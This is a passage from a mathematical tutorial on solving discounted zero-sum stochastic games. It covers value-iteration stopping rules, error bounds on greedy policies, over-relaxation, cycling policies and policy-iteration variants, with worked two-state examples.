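We don't know the starting distance, but we can bound it. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, then V* lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so starting from zero puts us at most 1/(1−γ) away. To come within ε it is therefore enough that γ^k/(1−γ) ≤ ε, or

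k ≥ ln( 1/(ε(1−γ)) ) / ln(1/γ)

When γ is close to 1, ln(1/γ) is very nearly 1 − γ, so k is roughly 1/(1−γ) times a logarithm. For a target error of 0.01, the formula gives:

| γ | Largest possible total | Sweeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 11,508 |

Greater accuracy takes comparatively few extra sweeps. At γ = 0.99, each further decimal place takes about 229 sweeps, however many we already have. A better starting guess also saves few sweeps. Starting every state at 50, the middle of the possible range, halves the starting distance and saves 69 of 917 sweeps.

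In some games the bound is exact. Take a single state in which the payoff is always 1. Then V* = 1/(1−γ), V_k = 1 + γ + … + γ^(k−1), and the distance is exactly γ^k/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 this trivial game really does take 917 sweeps to come within 0.01. In the stopping version of the game, 1/(1−γ) is the average number of rounds, and each sweep accounts for one more round of payoffs, so long games take many sweeps. (Some algorithms avoid this dependence on γ, and a later section covers them.)

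### When to stop

The formula above gives a number of sweeps before any computation, and the example shows how pessimistic it can be. Once the iteration is running, we can read off a better bound from the Bellman residual, the largest difference between TV and V at any state. By the triangle inequality,

‖V − V*‖ ≤ ‖V − TV‖ + ‖TV − TV*‖ ≤ ‖V − TV‖ + γ ‖V − V*‖

Moving the last term to the left gives

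‖V − V*‖ ≤ ‖TV − V‖ / (1−γ)

Computing the residual takes no extra work, because it is the largest change in the next sweep. The new list TV has at most γ times V's error, so its error is at most γ/(1−γ) times that largest change. To get within ε of V*, we can stop once no value changes by more than ε(1−γ)/γ.

The factor (1−γ)/γ is easy to leave out. For example, the pseudocode in *Efficient exploration of zero-sum stochastic games* (2020) stops once the largest change falls below ε. In the one-state game with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that test ends the run at sweep 460 with a value of 99.02. The true value is 100, so the error is almost a hundred times ε. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, the run has to continue until the change is about 0.0001.

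We can do better still by using the smallest change in a sweep as well as the largest, as van der Wal (1981) does in *Stochastic Dynamic Programming*. Suppose the last sweep raised every value by at least c. T is monotone and turns a constant shift of c into a shift of γc, so the next sweep raises every value by at least γc, the one after by at least γ²c, and so on. Adding up all future sweeps gives a lower bound on V*, and the same argument with the largest change C gives an upper bound:

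V_k(s) + cγ/(1−γ) ≤ V*(s) ≤ V_k(s) + Cγ/(1−γ)

Both c and C can be negative. The gap between the bounds now depends on the difference between the largest and smallest changes, so the bounds become equal when a sweep changes every value by the same amount. In the one-state game, the first sweep raises the value from 0 to 1, and both bounds equal 1 + γ/(1−γ) = 1/(1−γ). This gives the exact answer after one sweep, instead of an approximate one after 917.

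In the two-state example, the fourth sweep changes V(A) by 0.0192 and V(B) by 0. The bounds put V*(A) between 1.0625 and 1.0818, so the midpoint, 1.0722, is off by at most 0.0096. Running a second iteration from above also gives an upper bound. Starting from 6, the largest conceivable total, V(A) falls to 2.4, 1.444, 1.177 and 1.101. Running both iterations takes twice as much computation, and after four sweeps the upper bound is looser, 1.101 against 1.0818.

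### Why the example converges faster than γ

The table shows the distance shrinking by about 0.29 per sweep, although γ is 0.5. To see where 0.29 comes from, write a = 3 + v/2 and d = 1 + v/2 for the two diagonal entries of the table at A. One sweep turns v into f(v) = ad/(a+d). Both entries have slope 1/2 in v, so

f′(v) = ½ · (a² + d²)/(a+d)²

Both players' optimal mixtures use the probabilities d/(a+d) and a/(a+d), so the players match with probability (a² + d²)/(a+d)². At V*(A) the two probabilities are 0.303 and 0.697, so the match probability is 0.303² + 0.697² ≈ 0.578 and the slope is 0.5 × 0.578 ≈ 0.289.

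A mismatch moves play to B, whose value is already exact, so averaging leaves only 58% of an error in V(A), and discounting halves that. At v = 0 the optimal mixture is (1/4, 3/4), the players match with probability 10/16, and the slope of the update is 0.3125. The slope falls steadily between 0 and V*(A), so by the mean value theorem each sweep multiplies the distance to V*(A) by a factor between 0.289 and 0.3125.

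The fast rate depends on starting with the right value at B. If we start with V(B) = 1, each sweep only halves it, because play never leaves B. After four sweeps V(B) is still 0.0625, eight times the error at A in the table. So the example converges at the worst-case rate γ from a start like this.

In larger games too, value iteration often converges faster than its guaranteed rate. Errors shrink quickly when equilibrium play soon reaches states whose value estimates are nearly right, and slowly when play keeps circulating among states whose estimates are all too high or all too low. Raghavan warns that solving a discounted game can be quite slow in general, and points out that Shapley's algorithm computes optimal mixtures in each sweep but carries only the values forward to the next.

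### Solving the matrix games roughly

So far every sweep has computed TV exactly. In practice a program may stop the linear programs early, round the results, or estimate the expected V of the next state. Suppose each sweep produces a list within δ of the correct TV. Then the distance to V* after a sweep is at most γ times the old distance plus δ, and after k sweeps

‖V_k − V*‖ ≤ γ^k ‖V_0 − V*‖ + δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) ≤ γ^k ‖V_0 − V*‖ + δ/(1−γ)

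The first term goes to zero and the second stays. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.0001 in every sweep can add up to 0.01. This happens when every computed value is too high by exactly δ, because the iteration then converges to V* + δ/(1−γ). In the two-state example, the bound allows a total error of 0.02 when each sweep has an error of 0.01. If that error always lowers V(A), the iteration ends about 0.014 short, because each sweep multiplies past errors by 0.289.

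Early errors matter less than late ones, because an error made j sweeps ago contributes at most γ^j times its original size. With γ = 1/2, an error of 0.1 in the first of ten sweeps contributes less than 0.0002 at the end. A program can therefore solve the first matrix games roughly and the later ones more accurately. The stopping rule must also account for the observed change differing from the true residual by up to δ, so the error of the old list is at most (observed change + δ)/(1−γ).

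There are two places where the error can come in. Perolat, Scherrer and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, treat them separately: a mixture that falls short of optimal in the matrix game by up to ε′, and an error of up to ε in recording the value that this mixture secures. For value iteration the two simply add, so δ = ε + ε′. (Their own bounds concern the loss from playing the resulting policy, which can be larger than the error in the values and is the subject of the next section.)

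Sampling is a common source of such errors. If we can simulate the game but don't know its transition probabilities, we can replace the expected V of the next state with an average over simulated next states. *Empirical Dynamic Programming* (2013) studies this version of minimax value iteration. The errors are now random, and taking more samples per entry makes them more likely to stay within a given δ. At γ = 0.99, though, keeping the final error below 0.01 means keeping each sweep's error below 0.0001. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so making it a hundred times smaller takes ten thousand times as many samples.

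### Updating one state at a time

A sweep computes all the new values from the old list, but we can instead write each new value into the list immediately and let later updates use it. Let D be the current distance ‖V − V*‖. Updating a single state s puts V(s) within γD of V*(s) and leaves the other values within D, so the distance never grows. Once we have updated every state at least once, all the values are within γD of their values in V*. We can update the states in any order, and update some many times before we reach others.

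*Doubly-Asynchronous Value Iteration* (2022) gives this rate for one-player problems, where each stretch of updates that covers all states multiplies the error by at most γ. The argument carries over to games because it uses only the contraction inequality, which holds state by state. A program can therefore mostly update states whose values are still changing, as long as it never permanently stops updating any state.

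The simplest version, called the Gauss–Seidel method in numerical analysis, updates the states in a fixed order and uses the latest value of each state. Van der Wal credits its use in Markov games to Kushner and Chamberlain (1969). It takes the same work per sweep as ordinary value iteration. In state C from the previous section, the minimiser either pays 0.1 and moves to B or pays nothing and moves to A. Ordinary value iteration from zero sets V(C) to min(0.1, 0) = 0 in the first sweep, because V(A) is still 0, and reaches the right value of 0.1 only in the second. If we update A first, V(A) is 0.75 when we come to C, so V(C) becomes min(0.1, 0.375) = 0.1 in the first sweep.

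The benefit grows with the length of the chain. If play has to pass through 50 states in a row before the first nonzero payoff, ordinary value iteration takes 50 sweeps to carry that payoff back to the first state. Gauss–Seidel takes one sweep if it updates the states from last to first, and 50 if it updates them from first to last. The worst-case factor per sweep is still γ, because the two methods are identical in a one-state game.

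### Over-relaxation

Another way to speed things up is to exploit self-loops, meaning transitions from a state back to itself. Suppose that in state s play stays put with the same probability p whatever the players do. Every entry of M_s(V) then contains the term γpV(s). Let N be the table without that term, so that val[M_s(V)] = val[N] + γpV(s). Ordinary value iteration plugs in the old V(s) on the right. But the new value ought to satisfy V(s) = val[N] + γpV(s), and we can solve this directly:

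V(s) = val[N]/(1−γp)

In terms of T, this equals V(s) + w·[(TV)(s) − V(s)] with w = 1/(1−γp), so the method multiplies value iteration's step by w. It is called over-relaxation because w is greater than 1. Reetz used it for one-player problems in 1973, and Diddigi, Kamanchi and Bhatnagar adapted it to two-player games in *A Generalized Minimax Q-learning Algorithm for Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2019).

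When the chance of staying put depends on the moves, w has to suit the smallest one. Diddigi and colleagues define

w* = min over s, a, b of 1/(1 − γP(s|s,a,b))

and replace V by T_wV = wTV + (1−w)V for some w between 1 and w*. The entry for moves a and b now contains V(s) with the coefficient wγP(s|s,a,b) + 1 − w, which is nonnegative exactly because w ≤ w*. The coefficients of all the next states are then nonnegative and add up to 1 − w + wγ. By the inequality for tables, T_w shrinks distances by at least that factor, which is smaller than γ whenever w > 1. V* is still the fixed point, since TV* = V* makes the step zero.

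If γ = 0.99 and the game stays in its current state half the time, whatever the state and the players' moves, then w* = 1.98 and the contraction factor is 0.980 instead of 0.99. This cuts the number of sweeps from 917 to 461. Diddigi and colleagues also show that T_w is the ordinary minimax Bellman operator of a modified game with payoffs w times as large, discount factor 1 − w + wγ and shorter stays in each state, so over-relaxation in effect skips some of the rounds in which the state doesn't change.

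If even one pair of moves is certain to leave its state, the condition fails, w* = 1, and the whole game loses the guaranteed gain. This happens in the running example, where a mismatch always moves play from A to B. A speed-up is still possible without the condition. In the example, starting from V = 0, w = 1.4 gives V(A) = 1.05 after one sweep and 1.0703 after two, an error of 0.0001.

In other games, a w above w* can make the iteration diverge. For example, if play alternates forever between two states and all payoffs are zero, then V* = 0 at both. Starting from the guess (1, −1) with γ = 0.95, ordinary value iteration gives (−0.95, 0.95), then (0.9025, −0.9025), and converges to V*. With w = 1.2, the first sweep gives (−1.34, 1.34), and the error grows by 34% every sweep.

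Diddigi and colleagues tested the idea in a learning algorithm that estimates T from sampled transitions. They generated random games in which every state had self-loops under all moves, with γ = 0.6 and five moves per player. After 1,000 iterations, using w* instead of w = 1 cut the average error from 0.68 to 0.35 in games with 10 states, but only from 3.99 to 3.59 in games with 50. A practical version, which must estimate w* from the same samples, had average errors of 0.49 and 3.75.

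In *Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Game*, Gautam, Mandal and Bhatnagar (2025) replaced the table of values with a neural network. They tried six values of w from 1.2 to 2.5 on two grid games with γ = 0.95, each in a 49-state and a 121-state version. In one game a guard tries to intercept an invader, and the other is two-player soccer. They measured the training loss, the average squared difference between the network's estimates and its training targets. With w = 1.2 the final loss was lower than the baseline's in all four settings, for example 0.021 against 0.177 in the larger soccer game. Larger values gave erratic results. In the larger soccer game, w = 2.0 gave a loss of 0.356, twice the baseline, and w = 2.5 gave 0.039. Across all settings, 6 of the 24 combinations had a higher loss than the baseline.

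These results are weak evidence that over-relaxation finds V* faster. The loss measures how closely a network matches its own targets, and Gautam and colleagues report neither the distance to V* nor the Nash gap of the resulting policies. The losses at different w also refer to different target tables. Diddigi and colleagues show that over-relaxation changes the entries the algorithm converges to, but not the value of each table. The new entries lie w times as far from V*(s) as the old ones.

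The theory doesn't cover these experiments either. The convergence theorem of Gautam and colleagues applies to linear approximations and assumes the contraction property. Under the soccer rules they describe, a player who steps into an empty cell always changes the state, so the smallest self-loop probability is zero and w* = 1. Every w they tried in that game is therefore above the range where over-relaxation provably helps.

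## How good is the policy you get from an approximate value function?

Value iteration ends with a list V that is close to V*, but a player needs a policy. The obvious choice is to play an optimal mixture of M_s(V) at each state s, as if V were correct. This is the greedy policy for V. If V is slightly wrong, the player solves a slightly wrong table at s and repeats the mistake every time play returns there.

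Let x and y be the greedy policies of the maximizing and minimizing players. Let L(s) be the lowest value from state s when the maximizer plays x, over all opponent policies, and let U(s) be the highest value from s when the minimizer plays y. Then L(s) ≤ V*(s) ≤ U(s), and the Nash gap from s is U(s) − L(s).

### From an error in V to a loss in play

Suppose every V(s) is within ε of V*(s). By the contraction argument, the entries of M_s(V) and M_s(V*) then differ by at most γε. Now put the maximiser's greedy mixture x_s into the correct table M_s(V*):

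- In M_s(V), where it is optimal, x_s earns at least val[M_s(V)] against every column.
- By the inequality for tables, val[M_s(V)] is at least V*(s) − γε.
- Going from M_s(V) to M_s(V*) lowers no entry by more than γε.

So x_s earns at least V*(s) − 2γε against every column of the correct table. The factor of 2 arises because V may undervalue an optimal mixture and overvalue x_s.

That is the loss from one round. Over the whole game, by Sorin's bound for approximately optimal play, a loss of at most 2γε per round adds up to at most 1/(1−γ) times as much:

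V*(s) − L(s) ≤ 2γε/(1−γ)

The same argument for the minimiser bounds U(s) − V*(s) by the same amount, so the Nash gap is at most 4γε/(1−γ). The factor 1/(1−γ) is the expected number of rounds in the stopping version of the game, and the bound allows for the largest possible mistake in every round. At γ = 0.99, with an error of 0.01 in V, each player could lose up to 1.98, for a Nash gap of up to 3.96.

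### A bound that doesn't need V*

We rarely know ε because we rarely know V*. But after every sweep we can compute the Bellman residual δ, the largest difference between TV and V, which also bounds the gap.

Fix the maximiser's greedy policy x and let T_x be the operator that takes the worst column for x instead of the value of the table:

(T_xV)(s) = min over b of Σ_a x_s(a) M_s(V)_ab

This is the Bellman operator of the decision process that the minimiser faces against x. It is a contraction with factor γ, and its fixed point is L. Since x_s is optimal in M_s(V), its worst column there gives exactly val[M_s(V)], so T_xV = TV. The residual of V is therefore also at most δ in the minimiser's one-player problem, and the stopping bound from the previous section gives ‖V − L‖ ≤ δ/(1−γ). By the mirror-image argument, ‖V − U‖ ≤ δ/(1−γ). Both L and U are within δ/(1−γ) of the same list, so

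gap ≤ 2δ/(1−γ)

Measuring from TV instead of V tightens the bound by a factor of γ. Since TV = T_xV and L = T_xL, the distance between TV and L is at most γ times the distance between V and L, which makes it at most γδ/(1−γ). The same holds for U, so the gap is at most 2γδ/(1−γ). *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* uses this tighter bound to decide when its algorithms can stop.

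The smallest and largest changes in a sweep give a better bound still. If TV − V lies between c and C at every state, then so does T_xV − V, because T_xV = TV. Van der Wal's lower bound on V*, applied to T_x, therefore gives L ≥ TV + cγ/(1−γ). Likewise U ≤ TV + Cγ/(1−γ), so

gap ≤ γ(C − c)/(1−γ)

This is never worse than the previous bound, because c ≥ −δ and C ≤ δ. It is also unaffected by errors that are the same at every state. Adding 100 to every V(s) adds 100γ to every entry of every table and changes neither player's mixture, but it makes ε about 100 and raises δ by as much as 100(1−γ).

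In a game with payoffs between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, value iteration from zero needs at most 917 sweeps to bring the values within 0.01 of V*. With that error, the first bound still allows the greedy pair a gap of almost 4. But because the iteration starts from zero, every change in sweep k+1 lies between 0 and γ^k, so the bound from the smallest and largest changes guarantees a gap below 0.01 for the mixtures computed in sweep 917. The bound 2γδ/(1−γ) needs 986 sweeps to guarantee the same gap.

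This guarantee requires no extra computation, because the sweep that computes TV also produces the mixtures that are greedy for V. *Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting* (2026) uses the same approach in a more general model, where the discount factor may vary with the state. It constructs an ε-Nash equilibrium from value iteration and bounds the error by the difference between two successive lists of values.

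### The exact gap in the two-state example

Suppose we stop value iteration in the running example after one sweep, with V(A) = 0.75 and V(B) = 0. The table at A is then the same as in the first round of the two-round game, so both players choose move 1 with probability 0.289 instead of the optimal 0.303.

To find out exactly what this costs, fix one player's policy and solve the other player's decision process. Against the minimiser's 0.289, a maximiser who plays 1 collects 3 × 0.289 = 0.868 on average and stays in A with probability 0.289. One who plays 2 collects 0.711 and stays with probability 0.711. The Bellman equation is

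v = max( 0.868 + 0.145v, 0.711 + 0.355v )

Always playing 1 gives 1.015 and always playing 2 gives 1.102, so U(A) = 1.102. The minimiser's problem against the maximiser's 0.289 takes the minimum of the same two expressions, so L(A) = 1.015. The gap U(A) − L(A) is 0.087.

| Sweeps done | V(A) | Probability of move 1 | True gap | γ(C−c)/(1−γ) | 2γδ/(1−γ) | 4γε/(1−γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.343 | 0.750 | 1.500 | 4.281 |
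| 1 | 0.750 | 0.289 | 0.087 | 0.227 | 0.454 | 1.281 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.299 | 0.024 | 0.066 | 0.133 | 0.374 |
| 3 | 1.043 | 0.302 | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.038 | 0.108 |

After one sweep, the simple residual bound 2δ/(1−γ) is 0.91, about ten times the true gap, and the bound from the error in V is 1.28, about fifteen times the true gap.

The bounds are loose here partly because an error in V(A) changes both diagonal entries by the same amount, which barely changes the mixture. In the correct table, the maximiser's mixture of 0.289 loses 0.047 relative to the value, while the proof allows a loss of 2γε = 0.32. The loss also recurs less often than the proof allows. The opponent who exploits the maximiser always plays 1, so play stays in A only 28.9% of the time, and the total loss is 0.047/(1 − 0.145) = 0.055 instead of 0.047/(1 − 0.5) = 0.094.

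The gap can be computed without solving any matrix games, because a best response to a stationary policy can be deterministic. Each of the two best-response values in the gap therefore solves a system of linear equations, so the gap is rational whenever the policies and the game's data are rational. Here it is exactly 276/3185, although V*(A) is irrational.

### Can the worst case happen?

Lagoudakis and Parr extended the residual bound from decision processes to games in *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2013, first presented in 2002). They note that the bound is tight for games because it is tight for decision processes, which are a special case of games.

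A two-state game with γ = 0.9 attains the bound 2γε/(1−γ). In state D, the maximiser either stays and receives −0.18, or receives 0 and moves to state E, where all later rewards are 0. Moving is optimal, and both states have true value 0. Suppose the estimates are V(D) = 0.1 and V(E) = −0.1, so ε = 0.1. Staying then has estimated value −0.18 + 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.09, and moving has estimated value 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.09. A greedy player may stay, and will certainly stay if the reward for staying is slightly above −0.18. The player faces the same estimates on the next step and stays again. The total discounted reward is −0.18/(1 − 0.9) = −1.8, so the loss relative to optimal play is 1.8, which equals the bound.

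Subtracting 0.9 from both estimates changes neither comparison. The estimates are now −0.8 and −1, the residual is 0.1, and 2γδ/(1−γ) is again exactly 1.8.

However, the two players can't both incur the full loss from the same state. The residual satisfies δ ≤ (1+γ)ε because TV is within γε of V* and V is within ε of V*. The gap is therefore at most 2γ(1+γ)ε/(1−γ), which is below 4γε/(1−γ), though only slightly when γ is close to 1.

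### Checks that mislead

A pair of policies can achieve the game's value in expectation even when one of them is exploitable. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and the maximiser wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. The value is 0. A maximiser who always shows heads earns 0 on average against an opponent who flips a fair coin, but would lose 1 every time to an opponent who always shows tails.

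The running example behaves the same way. A maximiser who always plays 1 against the minimiser's optimal policy earns exactly V*(A), but guarantees only 0. When the two policies in the greedy pair for V(A) = 0.75 play each other, the total is 1.0716, which is within 0.0013 of V*(A), although the pair's gap is nearly seventy times that difference. If the minimiser's mixture leaves the maximiser almost indifferent between actions, the maximiser's mistakes barely change the total.

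Playing two candidate policies against the same opponent has the same problem, so a comparison has to use the best response to each policy. A maximiser who tosses a fair coin in A earns 1.053 against the greedy minimiser, and the greedy maximiser earns 1.072, but their guarantees are 0.667 and 1.015. If the two policies play each other, the worse one can even win. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock wins 0.1 per round on average against one who chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. But the best response to the mixed player also wins only 0.1 per round on average, while the best response to the rock player wins every time.

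Comparing the policies themselves with an optimal one can also mislead, in the opposite direction, because a tiny change in V can turn the greedy mixture into a completely different one. Suppose a state has this table, where the entry η depends on the estimated value of some later state:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | η | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

If η = 0.01, the optimal mixture plays row 1 with probability 1/1.01, or about 0.99. If η = −0.01, row 2 is at least as good in both columns, and the maximiser never plays row 1. Changing one entry by 0.02 therefore moves almost all the probability from one row to the other. Yet if η is really 0.01, a player who sticks to row 2 secures 0 instead of 0.0099, a loss of less than 0.01 per visit. So value iteration can keep switching between quite different policies after all of them have become good, and a program that runs until the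 policy settles may run longer than it needs to. However, a policy whose probabilities are all close to those of an optimal policy does have a guarantee close to V*.

In a large game, even one best response may take too much computation to find. A search that finds a strong opponent still gives a lower bound on how much a policy can lose, since the best opponent does at least as well. It gives no upper bound. The residual would, but Lagoudakis and Parr point out that it is essentially impossible to compute over a large state space, because it is a maximum over all states.

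### Errors in every sweep

When each sweep of value iteration makes an error of up to ε, the error in V can grow to ε/(1−γ), as in the previous section. Acting greedily on V can then multiply that by 2γ/(1−γ), so the player's loss can approach

2γε/(1−γ)²

At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001 this is 1.98, almost twenty thousand times the error in a single sweep.

Perolat and colleagues obtain this expression as the worst-case limit for errors in recording values, and add ε′/(1−γ)² for mixtures that fall up to ε′ short of optimal in their tables. The second term lacks the factor 2γ because a mixture never secures more than the value of its table, so these errors can make the list V too low, by at most ε′/(1−γ), but never too high. In the correct table, the player therefore loses at most γε′/(1−γ) through the wrong entries and ε′ through the imperfect mixture. These add up to ε′/(1−γ) per step and ε′/(1−γ)²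 in total.

Scherrer and Lesner proved, in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, that value iteration can attain the constant for recording errors, which many researchers had thought pessimistic because it is so large. Their example has one player and a chain of states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. State 1 is absorbing and gives reward 0. In any other state i, the player either moves to state i−1 with reward 0 or stays with reward −2ε(γ + γ² + … + γ^(i−1)). Always moving is optimal and gives a total reward of 0.

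Suppose the value computed in sweep k is too low by ε in state k and too high by ε in state k+1. Scherrer and Lesner find that after sweep k, moving and staying look equally good in state k+1, while moving looks better everywhere else. The greedy policy may therefore stay in state k+1. A player who starts there and repeats this policy pays the fee forever, and the total approaches 2γε/(1−γ)² as k grows.

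### Cycling through the last few policies

The player in this example does badly only because it repeats the latest greedy policy. The previous sweep's policy stays in state k and moves on from state k+1. If the player alternates between the two, starting with the latest, it pays the fee on the first step, reaches state k on the second, and moves on from there on the third. Paying the fee once instead of at every step cuts the loss by a factor of 1/(1−γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99.

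Scherrer and Lesner turn this into a general method. Run approximate value iteration as usual, keep the last m greedy policies, and play the newest first, then the one before it, and so on back to the oldest, and then start again with the newest. They prove that the loss is eventually at most

2γε/((1−γ)(1−γ^m))

For m = 1 this is the old bound. With the same γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001 as before, the bound falls from 1.98 to 0.21 for m = 10 and to 0.031 for m = 100, and it stays above 0.0198 for every m. They suggest m ≈ 1/(1−γ), which makes the bound at most about 1.6 times that limit. This requires enough memory to store m policies.

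Cycling works because each sweep of value iteration adds what the current greedy policy earns in one step to the discounted value from the previous sweep, which came from the previous greedy policy, and so on back. So V_k estimates what a player would earn by using the latest policy now, the one before it next, and the older ones after that. Cycling makes actual play match this sequence, whereas V_k may be a poor estimate of what the player earns by repeating the latest policy forever. By Shapley's theorem, some stationary policy is still optimal, but when the sweeps contain errors, a good policy that changes over time is easier to find than an equally good stationary one.

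Pérolat, Piot and colleagues (2016), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Strategies...*, extended the idea to two players and proved better bounds for cycling algorithms than for the stationary versions. The cycling algorithms also performed better in their experiments on randomly generated games. However, algorithms with errors in computing the opponent's best response did worse than those with errors from fitting a function to data, even where the former had better theoretical constants.

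### Average errors

All these bounds use the largest error at any state. In a large game, a program usually fits a function, such as a decision tree or a neural network, to a sample of states by minimising the average squared error. This average can be small even when the error at a few states is huge, and then the bounds are useless.

Perolat and colleagues therefore bound the average loss by average errors. Let ρ be the distribution of starting states and σ the distribution from which the program samples. They measure the loss as V* minus what the policy earns against a best-responding opponent, which is V* − L. In the version for root-mean-square averages, after many iterations,

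average loss over ρ ≤ 2γ√K/(1−γ)² × (average recording error over σ) + √K′/(1−γ)² × (average mixture error over σ)

K and K′ are concentrability coefficients. Each is a weighted average of ratios, one for each number of steps j, with less weight on larger j. The ratio for j is the probability that play is in a given state after j steps divided by the probability σ gives that state, maximized over all states and everything both players might do.

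Suppose σ is uniform over 1,000 states. No ratio can exceed 1,000, so √K is at most about 32. If the estimates are off by 1 at a single state and exact elsewhere, the root-mean-square error is only 0.032, but multiplying it by 32 gives 1, which is the right size if the players can keep play in that state. If no play can put more than 1% probability on any state, the ratios are at most 10 and √K is at most 3.2. If σ never samples some state that play can reach, the coefficient is infinite and there is no guarantee.

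This condition is harder to meet in a game than in a one-player problem, because the ratios range over the opponent's policies too. The sample must also cover states that the player's own policy rarely visits, since the opponent will steer towards states that the sample neglects. Lagoudakis and Parr study a game in which steering is impossible. Two partners in a business decide at each step whether to continue or to force a sale, and as long as both continue, the state follows a fixed random process. For estimates that are linear combinations of given features, their method needs no such coefficient in this game. The average error in V is at most 1/√(1−γ²) times that of the best available combination, or about 7 times at γ = 0.99.

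Perolat and colleagues tested a fitting algorithm on Alesia, a betting game. A token starts in the middle of five boxes, and each player has a budget of 20. In each round, both players secretly bet part of their remaining budget and lose what they bet, and the token moves one box towards the higher bidder's goal. A player wins by pushing the token off the board. The game has about 2,200 states and 220,000 combinations of a state and two bets. They fitted regression trees to at most 10,000 random samples of these combinations for ten iterations, then compared the resulting values with the exact ones from value iteration.

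The average error fell quickly, but even with 10,000 samples, every position of the token had some states where the estimates were wrong by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1. With errors that large, the worst-case bounds give no useful guarantee. The experiment also measured only the error in the values, not how much the fitted policies would lose to a best-responding opponent, which is the quantity the theorem bounds. That loss could have been computed exactly, because the opponent's decision process has only 2,200 states.

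## Is it faster to improve policies than values?

Value iteration carries only the values from one sweep to the next, although in the running example the greedy policies become good before the values are accurate. Policy-based methods compute the total payoffs the greedy policies would produce over the whole game and use these as the next values.

Ronald Howard introduced the idea for Markov decision processes in 1960 as policy iteration. The player computes the current policy's total reward from each state by solving a system with one linear equation per state, then switches to the greedy policy for those totals and repeats. No switch makes the policy worse from any state, and there are finitely many deterministic policies, so the procedure ends with an optimal one. In a game, a policy's total reward also depends on the opponent, and the two classic methods make different assumptions about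 how the opponent plays.

### Solving for the opponent's best response

Hoffman and Karp assume the worst. Their paper, *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* (1966), treated games that never stop and have no discounting. *Policy iteration algorithm for zero-sum multichain stochastic games with mean payoff* (2012) credits Denardo (1967) with finding the same idea independently for discounted games. The discounted version works like this:

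1. Solve M_s(V) at every state and keep the maximiser's greedy policy x.
2. Solve the minimiser's whole decision process against x. This gives L(s), the total that x guarantees from each state.
3. Replace V by L and repeat.

The guarantee never falls from one round to the next. Let x_k be the policy in round k and L_k its guarantee. As in the previous section, let T_x be the operator that takes the worst column for x at each state, so that L_k is the fixed point of T_(x_k). The value of a table is at least what any single mixture secures in it, so TL_k ≥ T_(x_k)L_k = L_k. The next policy is greedy for L_k, so T_(x_(k+1))L_k = TL_k. Applying T_(x_(k+1)) again and again therefore starts with an increase, and because the operator is monotone, it never lowers the list afterwards. The lists converge to L_(k+1), so

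L_k ≤ TL_k ≤ L_(k+1) ≤ V*

The last inequality holds because no policy can guarantee more than the value. Since L_(k+1) lies between TL_k and V*, each round brings the list at least as close to V* as one sweep of value iteration from L_k would. The distance to V* after each round is therefore at most γ times what it was before.

In the running example, starting from V(A) = 0, the maximiser plays 1 with probability 1/4. The minimiser's best response is to play 1 every time, so the maximiser is guaranteed 6/7 (0.857). The next two rounds give 30/29 (1.034) and 33/31 (1.065). Each round cuts the error to about 16% of its previous size, compared with 29% for value iteration.

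### Evaluating both policies at once

Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak (1969), in *Algorithms for Stochastic Games with Geometrical Interpretation*, take both players' greedy policies x and y, compute the total payoff from each state when x plays against y, and use those totals as the next V. This requires solving one system of linear equations, with one unknown per state, instead of a decision process.

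They noticed that the procedure is a form of Newton's method, which solves an equation by replacing a curve with its tangent, solving the easy equation for the tangent and starting again from there. The curve here is T. If both players' optimal mixtures at a state are unique, then raising the entry for moves a and b by a tiny amount raises the value of the table by x(a)y(b) times that amount, because the players reach that entry with probability x(a)y(b). (Any change in the mixtures has only a second-order effect, since each is already optimal against the other.) The tangent to T at V is therefore T_(x,y), the operator that holds both players' mixtures fixed:

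(T_(x,y)W)(s) = Σ_ab x_s(a) y_s(b) M_s(W)_ab

Newton's method looks for the W with T_(x,y)W = W, and that W is exactly what the pair earns.

In the example, one sweep takes v = 0 to 3/4, and the slope at v = 0 is 5/16. The tangent 3/4 + (5/16)v equals v at 12/11, so the first round gives 12/11, or about 1.0909. The second round gives 2388/2231, which agrees with V*(A) to five decimals, and after the third the error is about 2 × 10⁻¹³.

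| Rounds | Value iteration | Hoffman–Karp | Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75000 | 0.85714 | 1.09091 |
| 2 | 0.97697 | 1.03448 | 1.07037 |
| 3 | 1.04332 | 1.06452 | 1.07037 |

The first two methods multiply the error by a roughly constant factor each round. Newton's method roughly squares the error each round once the guess is close, as long as T is smooth there.

Raghavan reports experiments from Breton's doctoral thesis on random games with 15 states and 15 moves per player. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method was the fastest whenever it converged. Of the other two methods tested, Hoffman and Karp's was better for approximating the value, and value iteration was better for finding near-optimal policies.

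### Why the fast method can cycle

The method does not always converge. In 1978 van der Wal published a game on which it runs forever, contradicting Rao, Chandrasekaran and Nair's 1973 convergence proof. Ren, Lyu and colleagues restate the game in *Smoothing Policy Iteration for Zero-sum Markov Games* (2022). With the signs switched so that the maximiser picks the row, and with γ = 3/4, the game has one state F where the players have choices and one state where play has ended and all payoffs are zero.

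| In state F | Minimiser plays 1 | Minimiser plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser plays 1 | pays 3, stay in F | pays 6, stay with probability 1/3, otherwise end |
| Maximiser plays 2 | pays 2, stay in F | pays 1, stay in F |

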